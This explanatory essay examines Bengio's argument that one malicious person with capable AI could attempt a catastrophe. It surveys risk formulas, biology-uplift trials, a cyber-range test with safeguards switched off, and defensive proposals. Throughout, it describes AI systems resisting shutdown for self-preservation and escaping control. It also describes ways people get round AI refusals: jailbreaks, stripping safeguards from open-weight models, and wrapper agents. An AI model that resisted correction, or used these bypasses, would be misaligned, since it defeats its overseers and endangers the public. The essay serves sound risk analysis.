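# Bengio's single bad actor argument: could one malicious person with dangerous AI cause a catastrophe?

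## What Bengio argued

In May 2023, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued that once dangerous artificial intelligence is within many people's reach, one person with a destructive goal is enough to bring about an attempt at catastrophe. This single bad actor argument appears in his blog essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, in one of several sections on how AI could come to do enormous harm.

Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report (2026) and is scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit that looks for technical ways to make AI safe. For most of his career he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. ChatGPT and GPT-4 led him to shorten his estimate to 5 to 20 years, as he recounts in *Personal and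 Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023). He also saw how cheaply someone could turn a harmless language model to malicious ends.

### Alignment, autonomy, loss of control

An AI is aligned with someone when its goals and behaviour match what that person intends. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) explains misalignment by comparing it to a problem with contracts. Party A relies on Party B to achieve something but cannot list every circumstance in advance, so B can follow the letter of the agreement and still violate its spirit. If A is a human and B is an AI, misalignment is the gap between what the human meant and what the AI pursues. The article also describes a gap between a malicious operator and the rest of society, since an AI that does exactly what a terrorist wants is aligned with the terrorist but misaligned with society.

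Autonomy means acting without a human approving each step. A chatbot that only answers questions has little autonomy, but in 2023 Auto-GPT showed how easily it could be given more, by using ChatGPT's answers to choose actions on the internet. Bengio defines an autonomous goal-directed entity as one that sets its own goals and acts on them, though these may be subgoals of something a human asked for. A system that follows human instructions can therefore still become autonomous, because pursuing a distant goal requires it to work out intermediate steps that nobody chose for it.

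Loss of control occurs when an AI pursues goals that its operators can no longer correct or stop. Bengio's usual example is an AI whose goal requires it to keep running, which gives it a reason to resist being switched off. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), prepared for a US Senate subcommittee, he notes that a human may build in this survival objective on purpose, or it may arise as a means to another goal.

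### From brains to a buildable rogue AI

The essay opens by defining a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity, possibly endangering whole societies, the species or the biosphere. The system doesn't have to be disobedient, despite the word "rogue". One that kills millions because its owner told it to counts just as much as one that has escaped its owner's control. The definition also includes systems that may never hurt anyone, since it depends on what a system *could* do.

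The first of Bengio's two hypotheses is that human-level intelligence is possible in a machine because brains are biological machines. He says there is a general scientific consensus on this. He thinks anyone who rejects the hypothesis must either believe in some supernatural ingredient or deny that intelligence comes down to computations that could run on other hardware.

The second hypothesis is that a computer with human-level learning abilities would generally surpass us. An AI can copy itself onto many machines and pool what all the copies learn, and it can read nearly the whole internet, which no person could. Bengio concedes that evolution gave brains some tricks that AI still lacks. But evolution was limited to about 12 watts per brain, while a cluster of 10,000 of the chips that train large language models draws roughly a million watts.

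Claim 1 is that, if both hypotheses hold, people could build a superintelligent AI (smarter than humans across the board) that pursues goals on its own. Bengio argues briefly that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, already produces goal-directed AI at some level of performance, and that the hypotheses imply AI could become superintelligent.

Claim 2 is that such an AI would be potentially rogue unless its goals strictly include the well-being of humanity and the biosphere. Bengio imagines someone asking an AI to fix climate change. The AI designs a virus that decimates the human population, because the instructions were vague about harm and people are the main obstacle. He acknowledges that harm is possible but not certain. He replies that nobody has yet worked out how to align AI well enough, and that a power gap between an AI and humans can amplify even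 a slight misalignment.

Claim 3 combines the two. As soon as people know the principles for building superintelligence, someone could build a rogue AI.

Bengio is explicit that these steps establish only that one malicious person with dangerous AI could cause a catastrophe. To argue that someone will, he turns to how people behave.

Bengio calls the recipe for a rogue AI "only a matter of time, according to Claim 3", but Claim 3 is conditional. It covers what becomes possible after researchers find the principles, not when or whether they will find them. For that, the argument relies on his forecast of 5 to 20 years. However, the argument does not require superintelligence. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, published the following month, he writes of "superhuman" AI, meaning AI that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks, and adds that an AI need not beat people at everything to be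 a major threat. One that had mastered language but not robotics could still persuade or pay humans to act for it.

### "Genocidal Humans"

Bengio asks how long it would take, once people know how to build a dangerous AI, before somebody did. He thinks the fastest route is for a person with the right skills and means to build a rogue AI on purpose and give it the explicit goal of destroying humanity or a part of it. To explain why someone would do this, he points to familiar sources of violence: anger, often caused by injustice; hate, which may come from racism, conspiracy theories or religious cults; some actions of sociopaths; and psychological instability and psychotic episodes. He doesn't estimate how many people this covers, or separate those who want to hurt somebody from the presumably far smaller number who want to kill on this scale.

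Would-be mass murderers do limited damage today because they are somewhat rare and individuals generally lack the means to cause a catastrophe. A public recipe for rogue AI would give them the means, especially if the code and hardware also became easy to get. Their rarity would then no longer protect society, because one person could cause a catastrophe.

Bengio contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which take huge capital and expertise. A single bomb destroys a city or a region, which is disastrous but local. In the FAQ, he adds that nuclear material is hard to obtain and very few people can operate the weapons, whereas anybody can download software or use a company's model over the internet, generally without a licence.

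Skill is also a weaker barrier, because people can instruct language models in plain words. Bengio expected that almost anyone could dictate a nefarious goal to a future system, even if the system understood it imperfectly. The safeguards of the time did not reassure him. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to avoid bad behaviour, but within months users had found "jailbreaks", prompts that free a model from its restrictions. He thought cheaper hardware and open-source models would probably let any hacker write their own standing instructions for a model, including genocidal ones. He added that the models of 2023 were fortunately not capable enough to carry those out.

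This part of the essay conflates two kinds of people. One builds a rogue AI, which takes expertise and money. The other gets hold of a finished system and types instructions to it. The point about plain language applies only to the second kind, and far more people could do what they do. Bengio writes in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) that the cost of training the most advanced systems is growing so fast that few organisations will be able to afford it, while anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can cheaply use it or fine-tune it (train it a little further). If so, a published or stolen model would give many more people the means to cause harm than published instructions for building one would.

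### The argument in five premises

Bengio never sets the argument out as a numbered list. Laid out that way, it needs five premises:

1. **Capability.** People know how to build an AI that could cause a catastrophe if it had that goal.
2. **Access.** Many people can build, obtain or instruct such an AI.
3. **Willingness.** At least one of them wants mass destruction.
4. **Execution.** The AI carries out that person's goal instead of refusing or bungling it.
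5. **Failed defences.** Nothing that society has, including its own AI, stops the attack in time.

The first four premises are enough for a serious attempt. Most of the argument's force comes from how little premise 3 assumes. It makes no claim about human nature in general, and the decency of everybody else doesn't count against it. It also becomes easier to satisfy as premise 2 widens. In the FAQ, Bengio mentions Chaos-GPT, an AI agent instructed to destroy humanity. He took it for a joke, but one that showed how little effort it takes to give such an instruction.

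Premise 4 is a problem for anyone who hopes that alignment will be enough to prevent a catastrophe, because an AI that is faithful to its operator makes the premise true. The premise is false only if the AI puts society's interests above its operator's instructions, and keeps doing so when the operator tries to change that. Bengio cited the jailbreaks as evidence that ChatGPT could not resist such attempts.

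The conclusion that a catastrophe could happen also depends on premise 5, which the May 2023 essay barely argues for. Bengio writes that an AI could manipulate people through language, and that AI systems which discovered significant cybersecurity weaknesses could clearly achieve catastrophic outcomes. In both cases he pictures the AI facing a humanity with no comparable AI of its own. This gap is easy to miss because of how a rogue AI is defined. If it is by definition a system that could do catastrophic harm, then anyone who accepts that there is a recipe for one has already partly accepted that the defences might fail.

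The original text makes a good case that somebody would try, but mostly assumes that the attempt could succeed. Bengio took up that question soon afterwards. A poll for experts in the June FAQ treats society's ability to protect itself as a separate item, and in the 2024 essay Bengio argues that a majority of good AIs might well fail to defeat a minority of rogue ones, because some attacks, particularly with bioweapons, favour the attacker.

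### Three people who are easy to confuse

In the 2023 essay, Bengio describes a genocidal human who orders an AI to kill people. This is misuse because the AI does what its operator wants.

In the 2024 essay, Bengio describes a quite different kind of person while explaining why an AI might have a strong self-preservation goal. He suggests that a few people might give it one because they would be glad to see AI rule and perhaps care more about intelligence than about humanity. Such a person need not order a massacre, or even want one. Humans might turn the AI off, so a plausible strategy for preserving itself is to control them or get rid of them. The result is a loss of control that the person has arranged deliberately.

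In April 2026, Bengio again described such a person, telling the 80,000 Hours podcast that somebody who wants AIs to replace humanity could remove an AI's guardrail or tell it to "fend for yourself". The 2023 list of anger, hate and mental illness does not include this motive. The omission matters because in the essay Bengio hoped that less misery and better mental health care would reduce the number of genocidal humans, and it is hard to see how either would change the mind of someone who has thought it through and concluded that AIs should replace humanity.

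Bengio also considers people who mean well but make a mistake. In one of his examples, someone asks an AI to fix climate change and it creates a virus. In another, military officers tell an AI to destroy an enemy's computer infrastructure, and it treats the enemy's people as obstacles. Bengio discusses these cases in separate sections, on the subgoals an AI forms for itself and on competition that favours more autonomous systems. In these cases the AI is misaligned with its own operator, so better techniques for making an AI do what its operator intends would help. The same techniques are useless against the genocidal human, and they might make that person's AI more dependable.

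Bengio doesn't always distinguish malicious users from careless ones. On Democracy Now! in June 2023, he said it would be enough for a small organisation, terrorists, a military or somebody with crazy beliefs to use dangerous AI "without the right safety mechanisms". That phrase fits a careless army, but a terrorist would probably not want safety mechanisms in the first place.

### Why the malicious case comes first

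Bengio puts the genocidal human before the other routes to catastrophe because, according to his summary, this scenario is the simplest to understand. Readers already know how a person becomes a bad actor, but they need some theory, about instrumental subgoals or systems that learn to tamper with their own rewards, to see how an AI with innocent instructions could end up with dangerous goals. Bengio acknowledges at the start that AI scientists disagreed deeply about that kind of danger in 2023.

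The order also has a tactical advantage. Readers who regard machines with their own drives as science fiction can still follow the argument up to the point where a malicious person attempts to cause a catastrophe, and Bengio holds that the risk of such an attempt would alone justify massive investment in policy and research. The unintended routes to catastrophe then add to a risk these readers have already accepted.

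It also means that progress on alignment doesn't refute the argument. Bengio had already written in his summary that people could know how to build safe superintelligence without knowing how to prevent rogue AIs "from also being built". He has kept this view while becoming more optimistic about a technical solution. Fortune (2026) reported in January that his optimism about one had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. When he described that solution to 80,000 Hours three months later, he said he hopes for a guarantee that an AI won't do something bad of its own accord, but that this doesn't cover what bad people do with the AI.

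## How likely it is that someone would try and succeed

In June 2023, Bengio opened his FAQ with a poll that breaks the risk from rogue AI into four statements. He asked AI and policy experts how probable each one is:

- **A.** Within 10 years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- **B.** If A is true, someone on Earth will intentionally instruct such an AI to do something that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
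- **C.** If A is true, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of preserving itself.
- **D.** Even if A happens, followed by B or C, existing defensive measures will protect us from catastrophe.

All four assume that society makes no relevant structural or regulatory change. Bengio then puts the approximate risk of a catastrophe at

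PA × (1 − (1 − PB)(1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

The middle factor is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, and the last factor is the chance that the defences fail. Suppose an expert answers 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8. The chance that neither B nor C happens is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the middle factor is 0.8 and the risk is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 8%. If the expert were certain that nobody would give a catastrophic order, PB would be zero, but the risk would still be 5% because somebody might make a dangerously misaligned AI. That would usually happen by mistake, but C also covers someone giving an AI a survival goal on purpose.

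The formula treats B and C as independent. If they tend to happen together, the risk is lower. In the extreme case, where C happens only when B does, it falls from 8% to 6%. The formula also has no term for an AI that refuses the order or bungles it, so anyone who expects refusals has to count them as a defence under D.

But D counts only existing defences, so the result is an estimate for a society that adds no new ones, and Bengio presents it as the risk under the status quo. Someone who expects better defences by the time superhuman AI arrives, perhaps built with AI's help, should put the actual risk lower. Bengio worries that today's protections, such as those against crime, evolved to stop humans and may not hold against a stronger form of intelligence.

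Since experts disagree, he recommends calculating the product for each of many sets of answers and then averaging the results, rather than averaging the answers first. For example, one expert might think superhuman AI is likely and defences are weak (PA 0.9, PD 0.5), while another thinks the reverse (PA 0.1, PD 0.9). If the middle factor is 0.8 for both, their risks are 36% and 0.8%, which average about 18%. Averaging their answers before multiplying gives 12%.

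### At least one person

Statement B can be likely even if almost nobody would give such an order, because it is about anyone on Earth. Call the chance that a particular person gives the order q. That person refrains with probability 1 − q. If N people have access and decide independently, they all refrain with probability (1 − q)^N, so the chance that at least one of them gives the order is

1 − (1 − q)^N

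Nobody has measured q. If it were one in a million, the results would look like this:

| People with access | Expected number of attempts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 100 million | 100 | almost 100% |

Next to his formula, Bengio remarks that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability "by almost as much". That is about right when few bad actors are expected in the first place. Cutting access from a million people to a thousand divides the chance of an attempt by more than 600. The same thousandfold cut from 100 million people to 100,000 lowers the chance only from near certainty to about 10%. It reduces the expected number of attempts from 100 to 0.1, but the probability of at least one attempt barely falls until the expected number is down to a few.

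The remark is even weaker for careless people, who are presumably far more common than people who want mass murder. If one person in a thousand would set up a dangerously misaligned AI, it is practically certain that somebody in a group of a million would do so, and the chance is still 63% in a group of a thousand. With PA at 0.5 and PD at 0.8, cutting access from a million people to a thousand lowers the total risk from 10% to about 6%. The risk falls much further only if the people who keep access are also more careful than average.

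The number of attacks matters for statement D as well. If defences stop 99% of attacks, a single attack has a 1% chance of getting through, but the chance that at least one of 100 attacks gets through is 63%. So an expert can't sensibly answer D without first deciding how many attacks to expect.

I would not read the table as a forecast, because the assumption of independence is false.

A cult, an online movement or a widely shared trick for getting round an AI's safeguards would produce attempts in clusters. For the same average q, clustering makes it less likely that anyone tries, and more likely that several people try at once. Not knowing q has a similar effect. If q is equally likely to be zero or two in a million, the chance that at least one of a million people tries is 43%, even though the average q is one in a million.

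Would-be attackers also differ in skill. If only one in a hundred could get an AI to do real damage, the chance of a competent attempt among a million users would be 1% instead of 63%. An AI that takes less skill to misuse raises the fraction who can do such damage, even if nobody's motives change.

### People who want mass death

Bengio uses history to argue that someone would order a computer to destroy humanity. In his FAQ, he answers the question of why anyone in their right mind would do so by citing genocides, wars that killed a significant fraction of the instigators' own people, and arms races. He responds to the suggestion that people won't build something they know to be unsafe by saying that people can be greedy, malicious or badly mistaken. He gives the example of the first atomic bomb test in 1945, which went ahead despite uncertainty about whether it could ignite the atmosphere.

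Most of these examples are about states, which act through thousands of people and usually have goals other than killing everyone. The bomb test was reckless, so it supports C better than B. We can't infer much from any of this about q for a private individual.

In *Existential Terrorism*, the terrorism researchers Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) examine individuals and groups that might want to cause human extinction or a global collapse of civilisation. They consider it almost certain that, out of 8 billion people, at least a handful will decide that exterminating humanity is the answer to their problems or ambitions. They therefore agree with Bengio that someone would be willing to try. They are reassured, however, that one person can do much less than a group, and that few ideologies could unite a group around ending the world.

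Kallenborn and Ackerman name three kinds of belief that might lead someone to try to destroy humanity. Some groups believe that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can replace it. Some extreme environmentalists want humanity gone for the sake of other species, and one radical group, RISE, sought to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small group it considered enlightened. Strong negative utilitarians believe that reducing suffering matters so much that ending all human life could count as altruism. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted this last view.

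Their main historical case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader came to believe that the cult had to bring on the apocalypse. After failing to win seats in the Japanese parliament, the cult turned to violence and sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as a device for causing earthquakes. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Aum is good evidence that an organised group can want a catastrophe and work towards one for years, and also evidence that such a group can fall far short of causing one.

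Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorism is extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term, though it is theoretically possible. This only partly answers Bengio, because they consider a worse outcome than he does. An attack could kill a large fraction of humanity without ending civilisation. They also put the immediate risk from terrorists with superintelligence at zero because no such system existed, and say the risk would rise as soon as somebody invented one. How far it would rise depends on whether building one takes a huge data centre or only a laptop and a cloud connection. They warn that even if it takes a data centre, a radicalised computer scientist with inside access could be dangerous.

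Their reassurance about groups also assumes that an attacker needs human colleagues. If an AI can do their work, the attacker no longer has to find other people who also want to end the world.

### Skill and patience

A more general objection to the single bad actor argument is that people who want to kill on a huge scale rarely have the ability. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggests in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that ability and motive may even be negatively correlated. He points out that somebody able to release a plague is probably highly educated and disciplined, with a promising career to lose. There are rare exceptions, such as the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years as the Unabomber.

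Amodei thinks AI will break this correlation by giving a disturbed loner the ability of a trained virologist. Besides supplying facts, which are often public already, the AI would guide an average person through a long process and help when something went wrong, much as technical support does.

Amodei thinks the best objection is that bad actors may not use AI's help. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't fit the military fantasies of many violent individuals. It might also take months of work, and most disturbed people lack the patience. Amodei calls this flimsy protection, because motives can change and ideological terrorists can be very patient, as the 9/11 hijackers were. He would bet that no attack will happen as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he worries about the total risk across millions of people and several years.

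Bengio's attacker needs less patience than Amodei's. Amodei mostly describes a person who does the work with an AI's guidance, so they can get bored, make mistakes or give up. Bengio's genocidal human gives an autonomous AI a goal and lets it work. We therefore can't conclude much about Bengio's attacker from evidence about Amodei's.

### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the first kind of help directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they had 153 people with little or no laboratory experience work in a laboratory in Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests.

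Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The study used a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Staff gave safety training but no protocols, and participants had to work out for themselves which materials they needed.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which is not a significant difference. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

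So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (more than a doubling).

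Tests done on a computer gave very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. The models often did even better on their own, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. The most likely explanation for the gap between the two studies is that laboratory work takes practical skill that a novice can't easily pick up from text.

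The laboratory trial counts against the idea that the AI of mid-2025 could turn an ordinary person into a capable bioterrorist. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, some tasks were simpler than their real counterparts, and nobody had to combine them into a complete project, so even the nine who completed the core tasks were far from carrying out an attack.

However, a trial of this size measures AI's effect on the average participant, so it could miss the exceptional person Bengio's argument is about. If AI made one novice in a thousand dangerous, a group of 77 participants would probably not include such a person. The trial also didn't test what AI does for people who already have training, and the models it used are now well over a year old.

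According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the result. They also predicted that if a future trial found that AI made success five times as likely, that risk would only be twice as high, presumably because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

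In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Over ten years, the chance would be about 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher one.

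*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, is closer to Bengio's case because it models lone attackers. It considers an AI that helps design attack plans and also raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the report equates to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the 0.85-point rise in probability gives roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, far fewer than the large fraction of humanity in Bengio's definition of a rogue AI.

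### The network test

In computer security, an AI can do the work itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which it describes as its hardest yet. Earlier networks had a weak point for the AI to find, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this one had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI told the AI to gain administrative control of the company's research systems and gave it no further help.

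Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs at the test, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

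The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not have had the same system. The network's computers had automated protection, but there was no security team, human or AI, to notice an intrusion and respond. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further caveats: one standard Windows protection was off, the software lacked the latest patches, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models better access than AISI had intended. The network was also small, with no real users and no cloud services. However, AISI thinks a bigger budget or a human guiding the AI could improve the results.

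AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. But its test is relevant to the objection about skill and patience, because the models needed neither from a person. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools for hours. In 2023, Bengio said that AI was not yet competent enough to wreak havoc. Since then, AI has become able to break into a hardened company network, at least when no security team is there to respond.

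Killing millions of people with a cyberattack would be much harder than breaking into a company. The attacker would have to find a target whose failure kills people, defeat the people protecting it, and do enough damage before the defenders could restore it. Amodei worries less about cyberattacks than about biological attacks, partly because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people. He also thinks defenders have a better chance of keeping up with them. He expects the worst attacks to be biological, but the novices in the 2025 trial still had to do the laboratory work themselves, and most of them could not.

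## Whether aligned AI would be enough

Aligned AI could defeat the single bad actor argument in two ways. It could refuse the malicious order, or it could help defenders stop another AI that obeys it. Bengio hopes for both, but he thinks that people can bypass a refusal and that the defence may fail.

### Whose intentions the AI serves

In his July 2023 Senate testimony, Bengio separates an AI's goals from its competence. He compares this to a contract, where the terms set the goal and the contractor supplies the skill. A user can likewise give an AI a different goal without making it less capable. Someone who wants disinformation instead of a report summary may only have to change the instructions.

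So a more intelligent AI is not automatically harder to misuse. That depends on whose intentions it is aligned with. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio distinguishes three kinds of misalignment, and making an AI more faithful to its operator would affect each of them differently:

| Who is misaligned | Example | Effect of a more faithful AI |
|---|---|---|
| The operator with society | Someone uses AI to launch a bioweapon | Makes the attack more likely to work |
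| The AI with its operator | A system discriminates against women although nobody intended it | Reduces the harm |
| The AI with both | An AI with a strong self-preservation goal escapes control | Reduces the risk, unless the operator wanted this |

In a June 2023 interview with The Hub, the physicist Max Tegmark said that some mass shooters want to kill as many people as possible, and that many of them would probably give that order to a superintelligent AI that always obeyed its owner. In the same series, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a co-winner of the Turing Award with Bengio, predicted that people would build machines to be "subservient to us", with no desire to dominate. That would deal with an AI that seeks power for itself, but a mass shooter could still use a subservient AI to kill people.

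An AI needs values against mass killing that its operator cannot override if it is to refuse reliably. If every capable AI had such values, the genocidal human in Bengio's argument could not find one to carry out the order.

### Getting round a refusal

In his FAQ, Bengio considers the objection that intelligence may be inseparable from goals. If so, nobody could give an AI a goal that contradicts its basic instruction not to harm humans, and its refusals would be much more secure. He concedes that people can't easily give up some goals, such as compassion. But he replies that a minority manage to ignore even these, and that most people readily take on new goals when they join a company or start a research project. He adds that AI researchers change the goals of learning machines all the time, and can make one focus entirely on winning at Go.

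The Go example is weaker than it looks because a Go program never had any values to lose. The objection would still have some force if retraining a broadly capable AI for mass murder also ruined its abilities. In AISI's network test, the models broke in with their safeguards switched off, which is slight evidence that retraining wouldn't ruin them, though switching off safeguards is a smaller change than instilling a new goal. The objection also has to hold for every capable system, because an attacker needs only one exception.

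The attacker might get that exception by removing a system's safeguards or by building a system that never had any. Bengio points out that the attacker could even use an AI with no goals. He is quite confident that people could build superhuman "oracles", which answer questions and have no goals, autonomy or wish to survive. But it would not be hard to write a wrapper, a program that keeps asking the oracle how to achieve some goal and acts on the answers, as Auto-GPT did with ChatGPT. Although the oracle itself still has no goals, the combined system is an autonomous agent with whatever goal the wrapper's author chose. Bengio concludes that a recipe for safe and useful AI is not enough, because society must also minimise the risk that somebody ignores the recipe.

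In 2025 and 2026, safeguards have worked best when a company runs the model on its own computers, where it can watch for misuse and fix weaknesses, but even there they are far from secure. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an article about the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Bengio cited cyberattacks in late 2025 in which hackers, allegedly backed by the Chinese state, used Anthropic's Claude Code. He said AI's ability to help hackers had grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block such use.

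In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio said it was impossible to prevent bad actors from using a dangerous open-weight model, because they can remove its safety measures. Anyone can download such a model, and the developer can't repair copies that other people already hold. A model's refusal to help therefore protects society only from people who can't alter the model or switch to another.

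### Control and coordination

In his 2024 essay, Bengio divides the remaining work into two problems. The control problem is the technical one of making a very capable AI behave as its developers intend and not turn against humans. Even if that is solved, people must still ensure that no person, company or government abuses such an AI, and that nobody anywhere loses control of one by accident. Bengio calls this political problem the coordination problem.

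Solving the control problem would not solve the coordination problem, because a controlled AI would reliably obey a malicious user. Bengio claims that if the coordination problem were perfectly solved, solving control "would not be an absolute necessity", because everyone could avoid any experiment with a non-trivial risk of producing an uncontrolled AI.

This is true mainly because it assumes coordination is perfect. If every government signed a treaty and every large company obeyed it, most accidents would not happen, but one person with a capable model at home could still violate the treaty. To deal with the single bad actor, coordination has to include some power to stop people who never agreed to anything. As long as coordination is imperfect, control still matters, because the defenders need AI they can trust.

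### Scientist AI

Bengio's own technical proposal does not remove the risk from malicious users either. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" trained to explain the world instead of acting in it. One part generates theories that account for the data, and another uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer is. The system is supposed to treat "someone said this" and "this is true" as different claims. If many people say the Earth is flat, it should infer that they hold a false belief.

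A Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail on another AI. Before the other AI acts, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the action violates a safety rule under at least one plausible interpretation of the rule. If the probability is above a threshold, the guardrail would block the action. It would do this regardless of who ordered the action, so it could stop a terrorist's agent as well as a malfunctioning one, provided that the terrorist couldn't switch the guardrail off.

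Bengio's Scientist AI paper describes the system as a way to prevent accidental loss of control and adds that "further measures are needed to prevent misuse". A bad actor could ask the system how to build a dangerous new weapon, act on the answer, tell the system what happened and ask again. This loop is the wrapper from the 2023 FAQ, applied to Scientist AI. Besides guardrails, the paper calls for security around the system and for legal and regulatory measures.

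By 2026 Bengio had worked out how to turn the predictor into an agent on purpose. He told Wiblin in an 80,000 Hours interview that one can ask it how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then choose actions based on the answers. This would make Scientist AI far more useful. But an operator who could remove the safety goal from the question would presumably still have a capable agent, which suggests that the safe agent might differ little from a dangerous one.

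In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio lists intentional misuse among the dangers that his nonprofit's research should help to reduce. But as he has become more hopeful about preventing unintended loss of control, he has come to worry relatively more about what people might do with AI. In the interview, he said that a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship was probably more likely than loss of control. One reader who commented on the interview had a less sinister worry, that many people would never ask a Scientist AI whether a plan was safe and would just ask it how to build a superintelligence.

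### Stronger AI for the defenders

LeCun accepts that bad actors are a danger, but says society has always had countermeasures. If bad actors get powerful AI, he told The Hub, the good people will have "more powerful AI", because they far outnumber the bad ones and have plenty of money. His example was social media, where companies already relied heavily on AI to take down terrorist propaganda and hate speech. He also said nobody has an incentive to build dangerous machines "except if you have bad intentions", which is the case Bengio's argument addresses.

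iNFOnews' *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio to focus on safer uses of AI* reports that, at a public debate in Toronto that month, LeCun said the more numerous good guys "can use the same, more powerful AI". Having more people with equally powerful AI is a different advantage from having more powerful AI. Having more defenders helps if they can share the work, for example by looking for flaws in the same software, but it helps much less if one successful attack is enough to cause a catastrophe.

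Bengio's May 2023 essay left out AI-assisted defenders, so it did not answer this objection. A reader pointed this out in a comment on the Center for AI Safety's summary of the essay, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. The commenter argued that to cause a catastrophe, a rogue AI must overpower a humanity that has superhuman or nearly superhuman AI of its own, not just the humanity of 2023. The commenter said this was the most common objection from sceptics who accept that human-level AI is possible.

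The same comment suggests ways to repair the argument. Alignment might be so hard that nobody can build a trustworthy defensive AI. Attack might be easier than defence. Or careful people might hold back from building powerful AI, perhaps because of a law or an agreement between companies, while a careless group goes ahead.

The comment also gives a toy example in which AI with a collective IQ of 200 can destroy the world, but protecting it takes 300. Suppose that the best AI gains 50 points a year and that malicious users are one year behind the defenders. When the malicious users reach 200, the defenders have only 250, and the world is unprotected until they reach 300 a year later. The defenders are ready in time only if the malicious users are at least two years behind. The numbers are arbitrary, but LeCun could be right that the defenders would have the stronger AI and still be wrong that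 they would win, because the lead they need depends on the attack.

### Bengio's answers

In 2024, Bengio replied to the claim that good AIs would win because there are more good people. He first argued that a well-meaning owner's AI may still develop dangerous subgoals of its own, so having more good owners doesn't guarantee having more safe AIs. This is a strong reply while alignment remains unsolved, but it doesn't address what would happen if alignment were solved, because the defenders' AIs would then do what their owners intended.

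He also argued that a rogue AI could choose a form of attack that favours the attacker, and he thought bioweapons were a prime candidate. An attacker could develop one in secret and release it at once, leaving the defenders to look for a cure while people died. States rarely use such weapons because a pathogen can mutate and turn on the side that released it. That risk would not deter a rogue AI that wanted to eliminate humanity, or a human who was willing to die.

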